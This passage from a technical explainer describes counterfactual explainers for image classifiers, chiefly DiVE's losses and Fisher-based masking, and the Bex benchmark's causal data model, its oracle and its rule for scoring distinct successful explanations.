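Here $f(\tilde{x}_i)$ is the classifier's probability for "smiling" and $\tilde{y}$ is the probability the user wants. With $\tilde{y}=1$, the loss is 2.30 when the classifier gives 0.1 and only 0.11 when it gives 0.9. (The paper leaves out the minus sign, but minimising the formula without it would push the prediction the wrong way.)

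The proximity loss keeps the counterfactual close to the photograph:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prox}} = \lVert x-\tilde{x}_i\rVert_1 + \gamma\lVert\epsilon_i\rVert_1.$$

It sums the absolute pixel differences and the absolute changes to the latent numbers, with the latent changes weighted by $\gamma$. The penalty on latent changes favours perturbations that leave most of the 128 numbers unchanged, so that the counterfactual alters few attributes.

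The diversity loss compares the directions of the perturbations:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}} = \sqrt{\sum_{i\neq j}\left(\frac{\epsilon_i^{T}\epsilon_j}{\lVert\epsilon_i\rVert_2\lVert\epsilon_j\rVert_2}\right)^2}.$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between two perturbations. For two counterfactuals, the loss is 0 if the perturbations are perpendicular and about 1.41 if they point in the same direction or in opposite directions. The formula squares the cosine, so darkening the hair in one image and lightening it in the other does not lower the loss.

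Perpendicular perturbations can still change the same attribute. Changing one latent number might move the corners of the mouth and changing another might bare the teeth, so DiVE could return several different smiles that all satisfy the diversity loss. These counterfactuals would be trivial and, to a developer, redundant.

### Masking with Fisher information

To steer the search away from the smile, Rodriguez and co-authors first measure how much each latent number matters to the classifier. They use Fisher information, which here measures how strongly the classifier's output responds to a small change in a latent number, averaged over many images. The full quantity is a 128 × 128 matrix:

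$$F = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_z \ln p(y|z)\,\nabla_z \ln p(y|z)^{T}\big].$$

The gradient $\nabla_z$ collects the slopes of the log-probability with respect to all the latent numbers, and the average runs over images, their latent descriptions and the two possible labels $y$. For a classifier with two labels, the diagonal entry for latent number $j$ works out to

$$F_{jj} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{(\partial p/\partial z_j)^2}{p(1-p)}\right],$$

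where $p$ is the probability of "smiling". Take an image with $p=0.5$. If $p$ changes at a rate of 0.2 per unit of one latent number, that number contributes 0.04/0.25, or 0.16. A rate of 0.02 contributes only 0.0016, so a slope ten times steeper gives a hundred times the Fisher information.

Rodriguez and co-authors assume that the latent numbers with the highest values mostly encode the attribute the classifier is supposed to predict. They built two versions of DiVE on this assumption. DiVE-Fisher sorts the latent numbers by their diagonal entries and divides them into as many blocks as there are counterfactuals. According to their supplement, it freezes a different block for each counterfactual. With 128 numbers and four counterfactuals, one counterfactual must leave the 32 most influential numbers unchanged, another must leave the next 32 unchanged, and so on. Three of the four counterfactuals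 can therefore change the most influential numbers, so they may still change the smile.

DiVE-FisherSpectral also uses the rest of the matrix, whose entries show which latent numbers affect the prediction together. An algorithm called spectral clustering uses these entries to sort the numbers into groups, and each counterfactual may change only the numbers in its own group. If the grouping works, all the numbers that control the smile are in one group, so at most one counterfactual per photograph changes the smile. The groups do not overlap, so the perturbations are perpendicular and the diversity loss is unnecessary.

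The assumption behind the masking is reasonable for a fairly good classifier but fails for a very bad one. If a dog classifier relies mainly on collars, the latent numbers for the collar have the highest Fisher information. DiVE-Fisher masks them, so its counterfactual has to keep the collar, which would have been the most revealing thing to change, and may turn the dog into a cat instead. DiVE-FisherSpectral is safer because the collar still gets its own counterfactual if its latent numbers form a separate group.

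### Counting successes with an oracle

Rodriguez and co-authors test for triviality with an oracle based on a network trained on VGGFace2, a large face-recognition dataset. They chose this network because it had learned a different task with about ten times as much data, which made it less likely to share the classifier's biases. A counterfactual succeeds if it flips the classifier's prediction and the classifier and the oracle then disagree about the image. If a counterfactual gives a bald man hair and both networks stop labelling him bald, it fails. Velazquez and co-authors later extended this rule for their synthetic benchmark.

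With two labels, this success rate is 100% minus the oracle score that Hvilshøj and colleagues proposed in the same year. If their explainers were scored by how often the oracle disagrees with the makeup classifier, the invertible explainer would get 10% and the pixel explainer 17%, so the pixel explainer, whose changes look adversarial, would rank first. An adversarial example counts as a success because it changes the classifier's prediction, leaves the oracle's unchanged and stays close to the original. A generator makes such images rarer, but Bender and colleagues list DiVE among the explainers that have no protection against small local irregularities of the classifier on realistic images. Some of DiVE's successes may therefore be due to these irregularities rather than to biases that a developer could describe and repair.

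Another problem is that the rule works as intended only when the classifier labels the original photograph correctly. Rodriguez and co-authors tested the explainers on 320 CelebA photographs, half of which the classifier had misclassified. Suppose it labels a smiling woman in sunglasses "not smiling", and the explainer corrects the label by removing the sunglasses. They want this kind of explanation, but it fails under a literal reading of the rule because the classifier and the oracle now agree. To succeed, the counterfactual would have to make the classifier predict a smile and the oracle stop predicting one.

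Rodriguez and co-authors ran 256 trials with different settings and random seeds and compared the explainers' average results, which is fairer than comparing each explainer's best run. All versions of DiVE beat xGEM+, which is xGEM rebuilt with DiVE's network design, on both success rate and similarity to the original face. The versions that used Fisher information did better than plain DiVE or DiVE with randomly chosen masks, and DiVE-FisherSpectral did best.

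The clearest numbers come from a classifier for the attribute "Young". In this table, xGEM++ is xGEM+ with the β-TCVAE as its generator:

| Explainer | Non-trivial counterfactuals | Attributes changed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive Exaggeration | 5.12% | 3.74 |
| xGEM+ | 18.56% | 6.92 |
| xGEM++ | 34.62% | 6.70 |
| DiVE | 43.51% | 4.81 |
| DiVE-Fisher | 42.99% | 4.82 |
| DiVE-FisherSpectral | 51.07% | 4.58 |

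DiVE-FisherSpectral produced ten times as many non-trivial counterfactuals as Progressive Exaggeration and nearly three times as many as xGEM+. Of the improvement over xGEM+, 16 percentage points come from replacing the generator, 9 from DiVE's search, and only 8 from masking based on Fisher information and clustering. DiVE-Fisher, which uses Fisher information without clustering, scores slightly below plain DiVE. Progressive Exaggeration changed fewer attributes than DiVE-FisherSpectral, as expected of an explainer that mostly changes the one attribute in question. Rodriguez and co-authors write that DiVE-FisherSpectral changed the fewest, which contradicts their table.

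The DiVE counterfactuals also stayed close to the originals. For smiles, a face-verification test based on the oracle's features matched 97.3% of plain DiVE's images to the person in the original, compared with 91.2% for xGEM+ and 85.3% for Progressive Exaggeration.

A further experiment used Synbols, a program that draws characters in more than a thousand fonts. Rodriguez and co-authors sorted the fonts into 16 groups of similar appearance and gave each of 16 characters its own group. The character is the causal attribute and the font is a correlated one, so a classifier could learn to recognise an "h" by its heavy lettering. They trained DiVE's autoencoder on 32 other characters, so it had never seen the ones it had to redraw. DiVE still found non-trivial counterfactuals, and the explainers ranked much as they had on faces. This experiment controls the bias much better than CelebA does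 because the experimenters introduced it themselves.

### What people saw

The success rates depend on the oracle, so Rodriguez and co-authors checked it against human judgments. They took 160 CelebA photographs, four for each attribute, and generated counterfactuals with xGEM+ and four versions of DiVE. Twenty people from different countries looked at the counterfactuals that had changed the classifier's prediction and judged whether the attribute was present. A counterfactual counted as non-trivial if the person's answer differed from the classifier's.

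The explainers scored almost equally on this measure. The share of non-trivial counterfactuals was 38.37% for xGEM+, 38.65% for plain DiVE, 38.89% for DiVE with random masks, 40.56% for DiVE-Fisher and 41.90% for DiVE-FisherSpectral. This ranking matches the oracle's, but the scores span only 3.5 points. With about 160 judgements per explainer, a number consistent with the published p-values, each percentage has a standard error of almost 4 points, so the ranking could easily be due to chance.

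The people and the oracle also agreed only loosely. The correlation between their answers ranged from 0.17 for DiVE-Fisher to 0.37 for xGEM+, so the oracle's answers account for between 3% and 14% of the variation in the people's. Rodriguez and co-authors stress that the correlations are statistically significant, but this shows only that the oracle's answers are related to human judgement, not that they are a good substitute for it. The study deliberately included photographs on which the oracle was unsure, so agreement may be better on ordinary faces. Still, the large gaps between explainers in the "Young" table were measured with the oracle, and the human study does not confirm gaps of that size.

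### Which attribute ought to change?

For a smile classifier, Rodriguez and co-authors reward an explainer for changing something other than the smile. Qiao and colleagues, who designed CECAS, penalise changes to anything the label does not causally depend on. An explainer that flips the classifier's prediction by removing lipstick therefore does well by Rodriguez's standard and badly by Qiao's.

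Using a traffic sign as an example, Qiao and colleagues argue that an explainer that turns "stop" into "go" by altering the sign's shape gives far less information than one that alters what is on the sign. That is true for someone who wants to know what the sign means, but an engineer who has to approve the classifier for use in a car would be more interested in the shape. If changing the shape alone can flip the decision, the classifier may also misread a bent or half-hidden stop sign on the road. Qiao and colleagues describe counterfactuals made under a strong penalty as "more faithful to causal semantics", which is faithfulness to the world rather than to the classifier.

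The preference for non-trivial changes has a similar defect. If a classifier relies only on the smile, removing the smile is the only faithful explanation, and a perfect explainer would have a success rate of zero under DiVE's rule. Any higher rate would come from adversarial irregularities or mistakes by the oracle. A success rate of 51% on the "Young" classifier is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much that classifier relies on attributes other than age. The rate can still help compare explainers on the same classifier, provided their successes reveal real biases.

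In an experiment that bears on both positions, Rodriguez and co-authors trained one smile classifier on photographs in which the men smiled and the women did not, and another on photographs without this bias. They counted how often the oracle classified the person in the counterfactual as a different gender from the person in the original. Their reference was the gap between each classifier's accuracy on men and its accuracy on women.

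| Classifier and requested label | Accuracy gap | Progressive Exaggeration | xGEM+ | DiVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased, "smiling" | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Biased, "not smiling" | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Unbiased, "smiling" | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Unbiased, "not smiling" | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

With the biased classifier, DiVE changed the gender in 22% and 36% of its counterfactuals. Those changes expose a real fault in the classifier, although CD would count them as errors. With the unbiased classifier, which was about equally accurate for men and women, DiVE still changed the gender in 10% and 7%. Most of these changes were probably side effects of the kind that Qiao and colleagues want to eliminate. The same edit can therefore be correct for one classifier and an error for another. The accuracy gap and the share of changed genders are different quantities,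 so they need not match exactly, but the results for all three explainers shifted in the right direction when the classifier was biased.

Most real classifiers probably rely on a mixture of attributes. Suppose one relies mainly on the mouth and slightly on lipstick. If DiVE freezes the mouth, it has to exaggerate the lipstick until the prediction flips. The developer learns about a weakness but may overestimate its importance, because the mouth is missing from the explanation. An explainer that freezes the lipstick instead hides the weakness. Bender and colleagues don't choose in advance which attributes to freeze. They want a counterfactual to change whatever the classifier responds to most strongly, even if that response is a flaw, and they ask for several different counterfactuals per image so that the less important influences also appear.

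The view of Rodriguez and co-authors is better for a developer looking for faults before releasing a classifier. A trivial counterfactual is still a useful check, though. If removing the smile does not flip the label, the classifier is not using the one attribute it was supposed to learn, and a search that avoids changing the smile could miss this.

The view of Qiao and colleagues suits someone who wants to learn about the classes themselves, such as a student who uses a classifier to see how cougars differ from cheetahs. The student would learn nothing about either animal from a counterfactual that changed the grass behind it. The view also suits someone who wants to change the real outcome and not only the prediction. A rejected loan applicant might flip the decision by moving to another postcode, but the move would not make the loan easier to repay, and it would stop helping once the lender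 fixed the model.

An auditor deciding whether to trust a classifier needs an explainer that isn't biased toward changing either the smile or the lipstick. An explainer that never changes the smile may make a sound classifier look biased, while one that never changes the lipstick may hide a real bias.

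## Bex: how the images and their causal attributes are built

Bex is a benchmark that provides a complete description of every image and a rule that gives its true label, both of which CelebA lacks. Velazquez and co-authors published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in April 2023 and used it to compare six explainers on synthetic pictures of characters. Pau Rodriguez, who co-wrote the Bex paper, was also first author of the paper on DiVE, one of the six explainers.

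### From a list of attributes to a picture

Bex produces its data with a structural causal model. A model of this kind is a list of equations, one for each variable. Each equation computes its variable from the things that directly cause it, usually with some randomness added. If one leaves out a small amount of noise, the model behind Bex amounts to

$$c\sim p(c),\quad y=c \bmod 2,\quad t\sim p(t\mid y),\quad r\sim p(r),\quad x=g(c,t,r).$$

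The sign $\sim$ marks a random draw. The model draws a character number $c$ from 1 to 48, and the label $y$ is the remainder when $c$ is divided by two. The font is $t$, and $r$ stands for all the remaining attributes. The generator $g$ turns all these attributes into the image $x$.

The character is the causal attribute because the label depends only on it. The font is a correlated attribute, since some fonts are more common with one label than with the other. The equation for $y$ does not contain the font, so changing a character's font never changes its true label.

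The pictures go back to Synbols, the drawing program that Rodriguez and co-authors had already used to test DiVE. Lacoste, Rodríguez and colleagues, in *Synbols* (2020), built it so that researchers could quickly generate datasets that test a particular property or failure of a learning algorithm. It takes its characters from Unicode, the international standard for encoding text, and its fonts from designers who publish them openly. Bex uses a modified version with black and white characters, and seven attributes describe each picture completely:

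| Attribute | Possible values | Relation to the label |
|---|---|---|
| Character | 48 | causal |
| Font | 48 | 6 or 10 fonts correlated, the others independent |
| Background colour | 2 | independent |
| Horizontal position | continuous | independent |
| Vertical position | continuous | independent |
| Rotation | continuous | independent |
| Scale | continuous | independent |

The first three attributes alone allow 4,608 combinations.

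The label is artificial. No visible feature distinguishes odd-numbered characters from even-numbered ones, so a classifier has to memorise which 24 characters belong to each label. This avoids the subjectivity of labels such as "Attractive". However, an explainer can easily change the true label by accident, because 24 of the 47 characters that could replace a given one have the opposite label.

### Fonts that predict the label

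Velazquez and co-authors correlate some of the fonts with the label so that the font can help a classifier predict it. They use either 6 or 10 such fonts, with a correlation of either 50% or 95%, which gives four scenarios. The remaining 42 or 38 fonts carry no information about the label.

The percentages can be read as correlation coefficients. With two equally common labels, a coefficient of 0.5 means that the font points to the right label 75% of the time, and 0.95 means that it does so 97.5% of the time. If 50% were instead the share of cases in which a font appeared with label 1, the font would reveal nothing about the label.

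Even a strong correlation might have no effect, because a classifier that had learned all 48 characters could ignore the font. To encourage it to use the font as well, Velazquez and co-authors add 5% noise to the character. If this means that a random character replaces one in twenty after the label has been set, half of the replacements would belong to the wrong label, and a classifier that looked only at the character would be right 97.5% of the time. In the 95% scenarios, a tied font would predict the label just as well, and the classifier would have to recognise only 6 or 10 fonts instead of 48 characters.

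For example, suppose the model samples character number 7. The label is 1 because 7 is odd. The model then samples a font based on the label, here a heavy one that usually goes with label 1. Finally, it samples the remaining attributes, which place the character on a dark background, slightly left of centre, a little enlarged and tilted by a few degrees. The generator makes the image, and the classifier correctly assigns it label 1.

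An explainer changes only the font, to a thin one that usually goes with label 0. If the classifier switches to 0, it has relied on the font, since the picture still shows character 7 and the true label is still 1. The classifier may also keep label 1 despite the correlation in the data. If the explainer had changed the character to 8 instead, the true label would have changed too, so a flip would have been trivial.

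Velazquez and co-authors expected the scenarios to differ in difficulty. With more tied fonts, an explainer is more likely to find one by luck. A random pick from the 48 fonts lands on a tied font 12.5% of the time when 6 are tied and 20.8% when 10 are. A stronger correlation should make the classifier depend more on the font. The researchers predicted that this would particularly help explainers that follow the classifier's gradient, because the classifier's output should then respond more sharply to a change of font.

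### A learned generator and a shared latent space

Four of the six explainers need a gradient, which measures how the classifier's output responds to a slight change in each attribute. Synbols can switch a character from one font to another, but it can't change the font slightly. Velazquez and co-authors therefore train two networks on Synbols images. An encoder predicts the attributes from the image, and a generator redraws the image from the attributes. They then make the benchmark's datasets with the trained generator instead of Synbols.

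The generator is a neural network, so an explainer can calculate gradients through it. The generator can also interpolate between fonts or characters, which allows a smooth search, but an image halfway between two characters may show a shape that isn't in any alphabet. Velazquez and co-authors acknowledge that the generator may also have its own biases.

The benchmark gives every explainer the attribute list $z$ of the original image, the classifier $\hat f$ and the generator $g$. The explainer returns $n$ changed lists:

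$$\{z'_i\}_{i=1}^{n}=e(z,\hat h,g),\qquad \hat h(z)=\hat f(g(z)).$$

The function $\hat h$ draws the picture and then classifies it, so the explainer can treat the classifier as if it worked on attributes. In the published code, *Bex*, an explainer also receives the images and the classifier's raw scores, but not the list of tied fonts. Informed Search, a reference method for comparison with the explainers, does have this list and deliberately changes the tied fonts.

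The search for a counterfactual starts from the exact list of values that generated the image, so no reconstruction error alters the image beforehand. The experimenter can also see what an explainer changed by comparing two short lists, the original and the explainer's.

The methods share one latent space mainly to separate the search from the generator. The generator alone accounted for about half of DiVE's improvement over xGEM+ on the "Young" classifier. Velazquez and co-authors regard finding a good latent space as a separate, hard and still unsolved problem, and they wanted a comparison that did not depend on it.

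An image generator is an essential part of some explainers. *Explaining in Style* (Lang, 2021) describes StylEx, which first trains a generator and an encoder together, guided by the classifier under test. This is the first of two steps. The generator receives the encoded image and the classifier's output for it. Training penalises any difference between the classifier's outputs for the original and rebuilt images, which makes the generator more likely to represent the features that the classifier uses.

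The second step, a search called AttFind, looks for latent coordinates that affect the classifier. For example, to find out what makes a classifier label an image "cat", it takes images that the classifier labels "dog". It shifts each coordinate up and down in every image and records how much the "cat" score changes. It keeps the coordinate and direction with the largest average increase, sets aside the images that this change affects strongly, and repeats the process on the rest. It stops when it has found enough coordinates or run out of images. To explain a single image, StylEx can then show the most influential changes separately or combine them until the label flips.

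Bex tests only AttFind. Lang argues that the first step of StylEx matters because ordinary generator training does not involve the classifier, and so does not specifically encourage the generator to separate the features the classifier uses. A generator trained on photographs of leaves might store yellow spots and leaf shape together, even if a plant-disease classifier depends only on the spots. In Bex, the attributes are already separate, so the first step would add little. It may be the main reason to choose StylEx for real photographs, but Bex cannot measure that advantage.

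AttFind may also work less well on Bex than in the space it was designed for. It looks for coordinates with a consistent direction and discards a coordinate if shifting it in both directions raises the score on average. This works for the width of a cat's pupils, which can only grow or shrink. Bex's 48 fonts have no natural order, so "up" and "down" mean little when the search has to choose among them.

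DiVE also has to give up its β-TCVAE and the 128 latent variables it normally masks, and apply its masks to a seven-attribute description instead. Explainers tied to their own method of generating images, such as the diffusion-based CECAS, cannot take part without giving up much of their design. Bex also leaves out methods that search in raw pixels, because their results can be as hard to interpret as adversarial examples.

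The shared space therefore allows a fair comparison of search algorithms, but it is a poor basis for choosing a complete explainer. Velazquez and co-authors argue that explainers which fail to find useful and varied explanations on such a simple dataset are very unlikely to find them on real data. This argument is convincing for Growing Spheres, which can search any space by sampling points at increasing distances from the original until the label changes. It is weaker for StylEx, because a latent space trained around the classifier might make the search easier than it is in Bex.

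### The causal classifier and Proposition 1

In place of DiVE's face-recognition oracle, Velazquez and co-authors use a causal classifier, which considers only the causal attribute:

$$h_{\text{causal}}(z)=\arg\max_y\; p(y\mid z_{\text{causal}}).$$

The causal classifier chooses the label that is most probable given the label's causes. For Bex, this means checking whether the character's number is odd or even. It needs no training images, so it cannot pick up the same spurious correlation as the classifier under test. It also remains correct if some fonts become more common, as long as the rule connecting characters to labels stays the same.

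The causal classifier reads the list of attributes, but the classifier under test sees only the picture. This would not matter if every picture came from exactly one list. One could then run the generator backward, recover the list and apply the rule:

$$f_{\text{causal}}(x)=h_{\text{causal}}\big(g^{-1}(x)\big).$$

Sometimes, however, two lists of attributes produce the same picture. Velazquez and co-authors state in Proposition 1 that if two lists $z$ and $z'$ have $g(z)=g(z')$ but different true labels, then for any deterministic classifier (one that always gives the same label to the same picture) there is a distribution of attributes on which its accuracy is zero.

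This example, which does not come from the paper, uses a plain font in which a "d" rotated 180 degrees looks exactly like a "p". Suppose "d" has an odd number and "p" an even one. An upright "p" and an upside-down "d" are then the same picture with different true labels, but a classifier must give both the same label. If it chooses the label of "p", it will be wrong on every image in a collection of upside-down "d"s, and if it chooses the label of "d", it will be wrong on every image in a collection of upright "p"s. The general proof works the same way, by putting all the probability on the description that the classifier gets wrong.

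Less extreme collections show why the best classifier depends on the data. If 90% of these ambiguous pictures are upright "p"s, always answering "p" is right 90% of the time. If the proportions are reversed, the same answer is right only 10% of the time. When a picture has several possible descriptions, the best available guess weights them by their probability:

$$f(x)=\sum_z p(z\mid x)\,h_{\text{causal}}(z),\qquad p(z\mid x)\propto p(z)\,p(x\mid z).$$

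The factor $p(z)$ is how common each description is in the collection. Changing $p(z)$ can therefore change the best answer, even when the picture and the rule for the true label stay the same.

Proposition 1 rules out a perfect oracle that takes only images as input and works for every collection, which is a good reason to give the causal classifier the attributes. The same proof would apply to a person who always gave the same answer to the same picture. Because the proposition concerns the worst case, it does not show how often two descriptions produce the same Bex image, or that a classifier will do badly on the distribution that Bex uses.

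The drawback is that the attributes can contain information that is missing from the picture. If an explainer replaced an upright "p" with an upside-down "d", the picture would stay the same but the causal classifier would change its label. The classifier under test would keep its label and so appear to have missed a real change. Intermediate characters cause a related problem, because the causal classifier has to give a definite label to a shape that a person might not recognise as either character. Velazquez and co-authors considered explaining everything in terms of attributes, without pictures, but rejected the idea because people could not interpret explanations that were not images.

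Photographs come without such a list. Velazquez and co-authors cite research showing that a model can recover the underlying attributes under additional assumptions, and that data recorded over time can help identify the causal ones. A synthetic dataset makes these assumptions unnecessary, but it also avoids a problem that explainers face in practice.

### How benchmarks for tables differ

A row in a table of loan applicants is already a short list of named attributes, such as income and age. An explainer can change these values directly, and a person can read the result without a generator. Bex puts image explainers in nearly the same situation. Two of its six explainers, DiCE and Growing Spheres, also appear in CARLA, an early and widely used benchmark for tabular data.

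*CARLA* (Pawelczyk, Bielawski et al., 2021) compares 11 methods on three datasets about income, consumer credit and criminal reoffending. It measures how many entries a method changes and by how much, how often it breaks constraints such as a ban on changing a person's sex, how often it flips the prediction, and how long it takes. The flip rate hardly separates most of the methods. With a neural network on the income data, eight of the ten methods listed reached at least 99%. The method of Wachter and co-authors reached 50%, and a method that approximates the network with a linear model reached 28%.

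CARLA does not cover methods based on causal models, because these usually need the true causal graph, which is seldom available. This is a serious gap for tabular data, where attributes often affect one another. For example, a person's income depends partly on how long they have held their job, so a method that treats the two as unrelated will underestimate the effort needed to follow its advice. Bex has the true graph but gives it only to the graders, not to the explainers. An explainer can also change a character's font without considering side effects, since the other attributes can stay as they are.

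Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues published *CEL*, a larger benchmark with 14 methods and 18 datasets, in July 2026. They object that CARLA does not fully fix the classifiers, data preparation or constraints, so differences in scores may come from the set-up. CEL standardises all three and repeats each experiment on five different splits of the data. No method was best on every measure. CADEX stayed closest to the originals, DiCE changed the fewest entries, and PPCEF and CCHVAE produced some of the most realistic results.

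All 18 CEL datasets are tables of numbers or categories. One, Digits, is derived from handwritten digits but represents each digit as 64 separate numbers. Furman and colleagues also keep only two classes from any dataset that has more, so the experiment uses only two of the ten digits. They leave more complex types of data to future work.

CEL controls the experimental conditions more strictly than CARLA, but it cannot show whether a method has exposed a spurious correlation. It measures the flip rate, closeness, the number of changes and realism, none of which depends on what causes the true label. This is true even for artificial datasets such as Moons (two interlocking crescents of points), where one could write down the rule that produced the labels. A method could score well on all four measures by finding few, small, realistic changes that flip the classifier's prediction, without showing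 which of the changed attributes had misled the classifier.

Bex can address that question for only one kind of image. Kareem and colleagues call it a notable exception to the lack of systematic comparisons of counterfactual explainers for image classifiers, but criticise it for relying on a single synthetic dataset and covering only some decision boundaries. The four scenarios vary the number of correlated fonts and the strength of the correlation, but the causal attribute is always the character and the correlated one is always the font. Because there are only two labels, an explainer never has to choose between targets.

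## Bex: how explanations are counted

For each image, Bex gives an explainer a score equal to the number of different useful explanations it found. Velazquez and co-authors wanted a new score because they thought existing ones did not reflect how valuable an explanation is to its users. The lead author's doctoral dissertation, *Towards Robustness in Computer-based Image Understanding* (Velázquez Dorta, 2023), gives the full rule, which first defines which changes succeed and then removes those that repeat one another.

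### Which changes succeed

A change must first be small enough for a person to relate the new image to the original. If $z$ is the attribute list of the original image and $z'$ is the explainer's changed list, then $z'$ has to lie in the set

$$P_r(z)=\{z' : \lVert z-z'\rVert_1\le r\}.$$

The distance is the sum of the absolute changes to all the attributes, and $r$ is the limit on that sum. With $r=2$, an explainer could change the font by 2, or the font and the rotation by 1 each. Switching the background from dark to light changes nearly every pixel but only one attribute, so this limit avoids the problem pixel distances have with lighting. However, the limit depends on the units chosen for each attribute, such as how many degrees of rotation count as much as a new font. The dissertation gives no value for $r$.

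An estimator flip is a change within this limit that alters the prediction of the classifier under test, which Velázquez Dorta also calls the estimator:

$$\text{EF}(z)=\{z'\in P_r(z) : \hat h(z')\neq \hat h(z)\}.$$

Many earlier evaluations stop here, because they have no oracle. Bex does have one, the causal classifier $h_{\text{causal}}$, which checks whether the character's number is odd or even. This makes it possible to define two further sets. A non-causal flip changes the classifier's prediction and leaves the oracle's label alone:

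$$\text{NCF}(z)=\{z'\in \text{EF}(z) : h_{\text{causal}}(z')=h_{\text{causal}}(z)\}.$$

A causal flip does the reverse:

$$\text{CF}(z)=\{z'\in P_r(z) : \hat h(z')=\hat h(z)\ \text{ and }\ h_{\text{causal}}(z')\neq h_{\text{causal}}(z)\}.$$

The successful counterfactual explanations are the members of either set:

$$\text{SCE}(z)=\text{NCF}(z)\cup\text{CF}(z).$$

The dog classifier provides an example of each combination:

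| Classifier | Oracle | Example | Name | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| changes | same | The terrier loses its collar, and the classifier no longer labels it "dog" | non-causal flip | yes |
| same | changes | The terrier becomes a cat in a collar, and the classifier still labels it "dog" | causal flip | yes |
| changes | changes | The terrier becomes a cat, and both models notice | trivial counterfactual | no, uninformative |
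| same | same | The photograph becomes brighter, and neither label changes | no flip | no, uninformative |

Unlike DiVE's rule, Bex's rule also accepts an explanation that corrects the classifier's mistake without changing the image's true label. Bex compares the classifier's new label with its old one, and does the same for the oracle, so an explanation can count even if the two agree afterwards.

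With two labels, a change succeeds in Bex exactly when it turns agreement between the two models into disagreement, or disagreement into agreement. Some causal flips therefore count as successes even though the classifier is wrong only on the original image. For example, suppose the classifier wrongly gives character 8 the label 1, and an explainer changes the character to 7. The classifier keeps label 1, which is now correct, and Bex counts the change as a success.

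### Why a causal flip counts

A causal flip leaves the classifier's prediction unchanged, so it is not a counterfactual explanation in the usual sense. It does not show what would have to be different for the classifier to choose another label.

Velázquez Dorta includes causal flips because he gives explainers the broader goal of finding all the attributes that make the classifier behave differently from the oracle. If an explainer removes the dog from a photograph and the classifier still labels it "dog", the developer has learned something important. A rule that accepted only changes in the prediction would discard that image. In Bex, a causal flip can show that the classifier fails to distinguish certain characters.

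This is a good reason to report causal flips, but adding them to the same total is more questionable. Most explainers search for an image that the classifier labels differently. When such a search changes the character but not the prediction, it has failed, yet it still gets a point under Bex. An explainer that reliably flips the prediction can never get a point this way.

Some causal flips also depend on characters that do not exist. The dissertation shows explainers confusing the classifier by altering a diacritic (a mark such as an accent). In other examples, they merge two letters into one or put an accent on a consonant. The oracle must still assign these shapes a definite label. Velázquez Dorta regards this behaviour as unavoidable without an optimal classifier. A benchmark could at least reduce it by accepting a causal flip only if the new attribute list matches one of the 48 real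 characters.

A single fault can also earn two points. If a classifier relies entirely on the font, changing the font produces a non-causal flip, and changing only the character can produce a causal flip. A developer would probably describe both as the same problem and fix them together, although the second result adds some information, since a classifier could respond to the font and still recognise every character.

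Like DiVE's rule, this one gives an explainer no credit for correctly showing that a sound classifier relies on the causal attribute. Velázquez Dorta accepts that trivial explanations can sometimes be informative, but argues that explainers find them easily, while non-trivial ones are hard to find. He also restricts the definition mainly to image classifiers, and recommends a more flexible one for advising someone whose loan application has failed.

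### How repetition can look like diversity

Several successful counterfactuals for one image may all show the same thing. A catalogue of evaluation measures from DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence, describes two common measures of diversity: the average distance between pairs of counterfactuals, and the number of pairs farther apart than a chosen threshold.

An explainer can score highly on either measure by repeating one effective change and varying irrelevant attributes at random. Velázquez Dorta gives the example of a gender classifier that responds to hair colour. It is useful to show that a new hair colour flips the label. A second picture that changes the hair colour again and removes some clouds from the sky is no more useful, although it may be far from the first.

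The average distance between explanations can be a misleading measure of diversity. Suppose each change is written as (character, font, rotation). One explainer finds that the classifier responds to the font in both directions and to the rotation, so it returns (0, 1, 0), (0, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another finds only the first font change and returns it three times with different rotations, as (0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 2) and (0, 1, −2). If distance is the sum of absolute differences, the average over pairs is 2 for the first explainer and 2.67 for the second, so the second gets the better diversity score even though it found less. Counting the pairs more than 1.5 apart gives a tie, with three pairs each.

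### Counting distinct changes

To prevent this, Bex compares the directions of the changes. For each successful counterfactual, it subtracts the original attribute list from the new one to get a change $\delta=z'-z$. It sorts the changes from smallest to largest by the sum of their absolute values and keeps the smallest. It then takes the others in order and calculates $\cos(\delta,k)$, the cosine of the angle between each one and every change $k$ already kept. A cosine of 1 means that two changes have the same direction, 0 that they are perpendicular and −1 that they are opposite. Bex keeps the new change if, for every $k$, the two are nearly perpendicular or nearly opposite:

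$$|\cos(\delta,k)|<\tau\quad\text{or}\quad \cos(\delta,k)+1<\tau.$$

Here $\tau$ is a small tolerance, for which the dissertation again gives no value. A successful change that fails this test is redundant. The final score is the number of changes kept, written

$$S_\#=|\text{SCE}_\perp(z)|.$$

In an invented example, $r$ is 2, $\tau$ is 0.1, and an explainer returns five changes that all flip the classifier's prediction. The fourth changes the character and also flips the oracle's label.

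| Change (character, font, rotation) | Size | Cosine with changes already kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | 1.0 | none kept yet | kept |
| (0, 1.1, 0.1) | 1.2 | 0.996 | redundant |
| (0, −1.3, 0) | 1.3 | −1 | kept |
| (1.4, 0, 0) | 1.4 | not compared | trivial |
| (0, 0, 1.5) | 1.5 | 0 and 0 | kept |

The second change repeats the first with a slightly larger font shift and a slight tilt. Its cosine similarity with the first is $1.1/\sqrt{1.1^2+0.1^2}$, or about 0.996, so Bex discards it. The third shifts the font in the opposite direction, and the fifth changes only the rotation. Five flips of the classifier therefore give a score of 3.

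Velázquez Dorta counts opposite changes separately because they can reveal different facts about the classifier. If darker hair and lighter hair both change the predicted gender, the classifier associates the original label with a range of hair colours in between. Either change alone would suggest a simpler rule. Rodriguez and co-authors also encouraged diversity in DiVE, but their loss penalises opposite changes as heavily as identical ones.

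The score gives an explainer one point for each influence it finds, whether that influence affects the classifier strongly or only slightly. Velázquez Dorta concedes that some users may care only about the strongest influence, but he argues that a more complete description of the classifier is generally better. The score also ignores unsuccessful and redundant results, so an explainer that returns three useful pictures among a hundred gets the same score as one that returns only those three. The first explainer's user would have to find the three useful pictures without an oracle.

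If the causal attributes of the data are unknown, Velázquez Dorta suggests applying the same procedure to estimator flips, although he considers any evaluation without causal information incomplete. In the example, this version would also keep the change of character, which is perpendicular to the other three, raising the score to 4.

### Copies that pass the test

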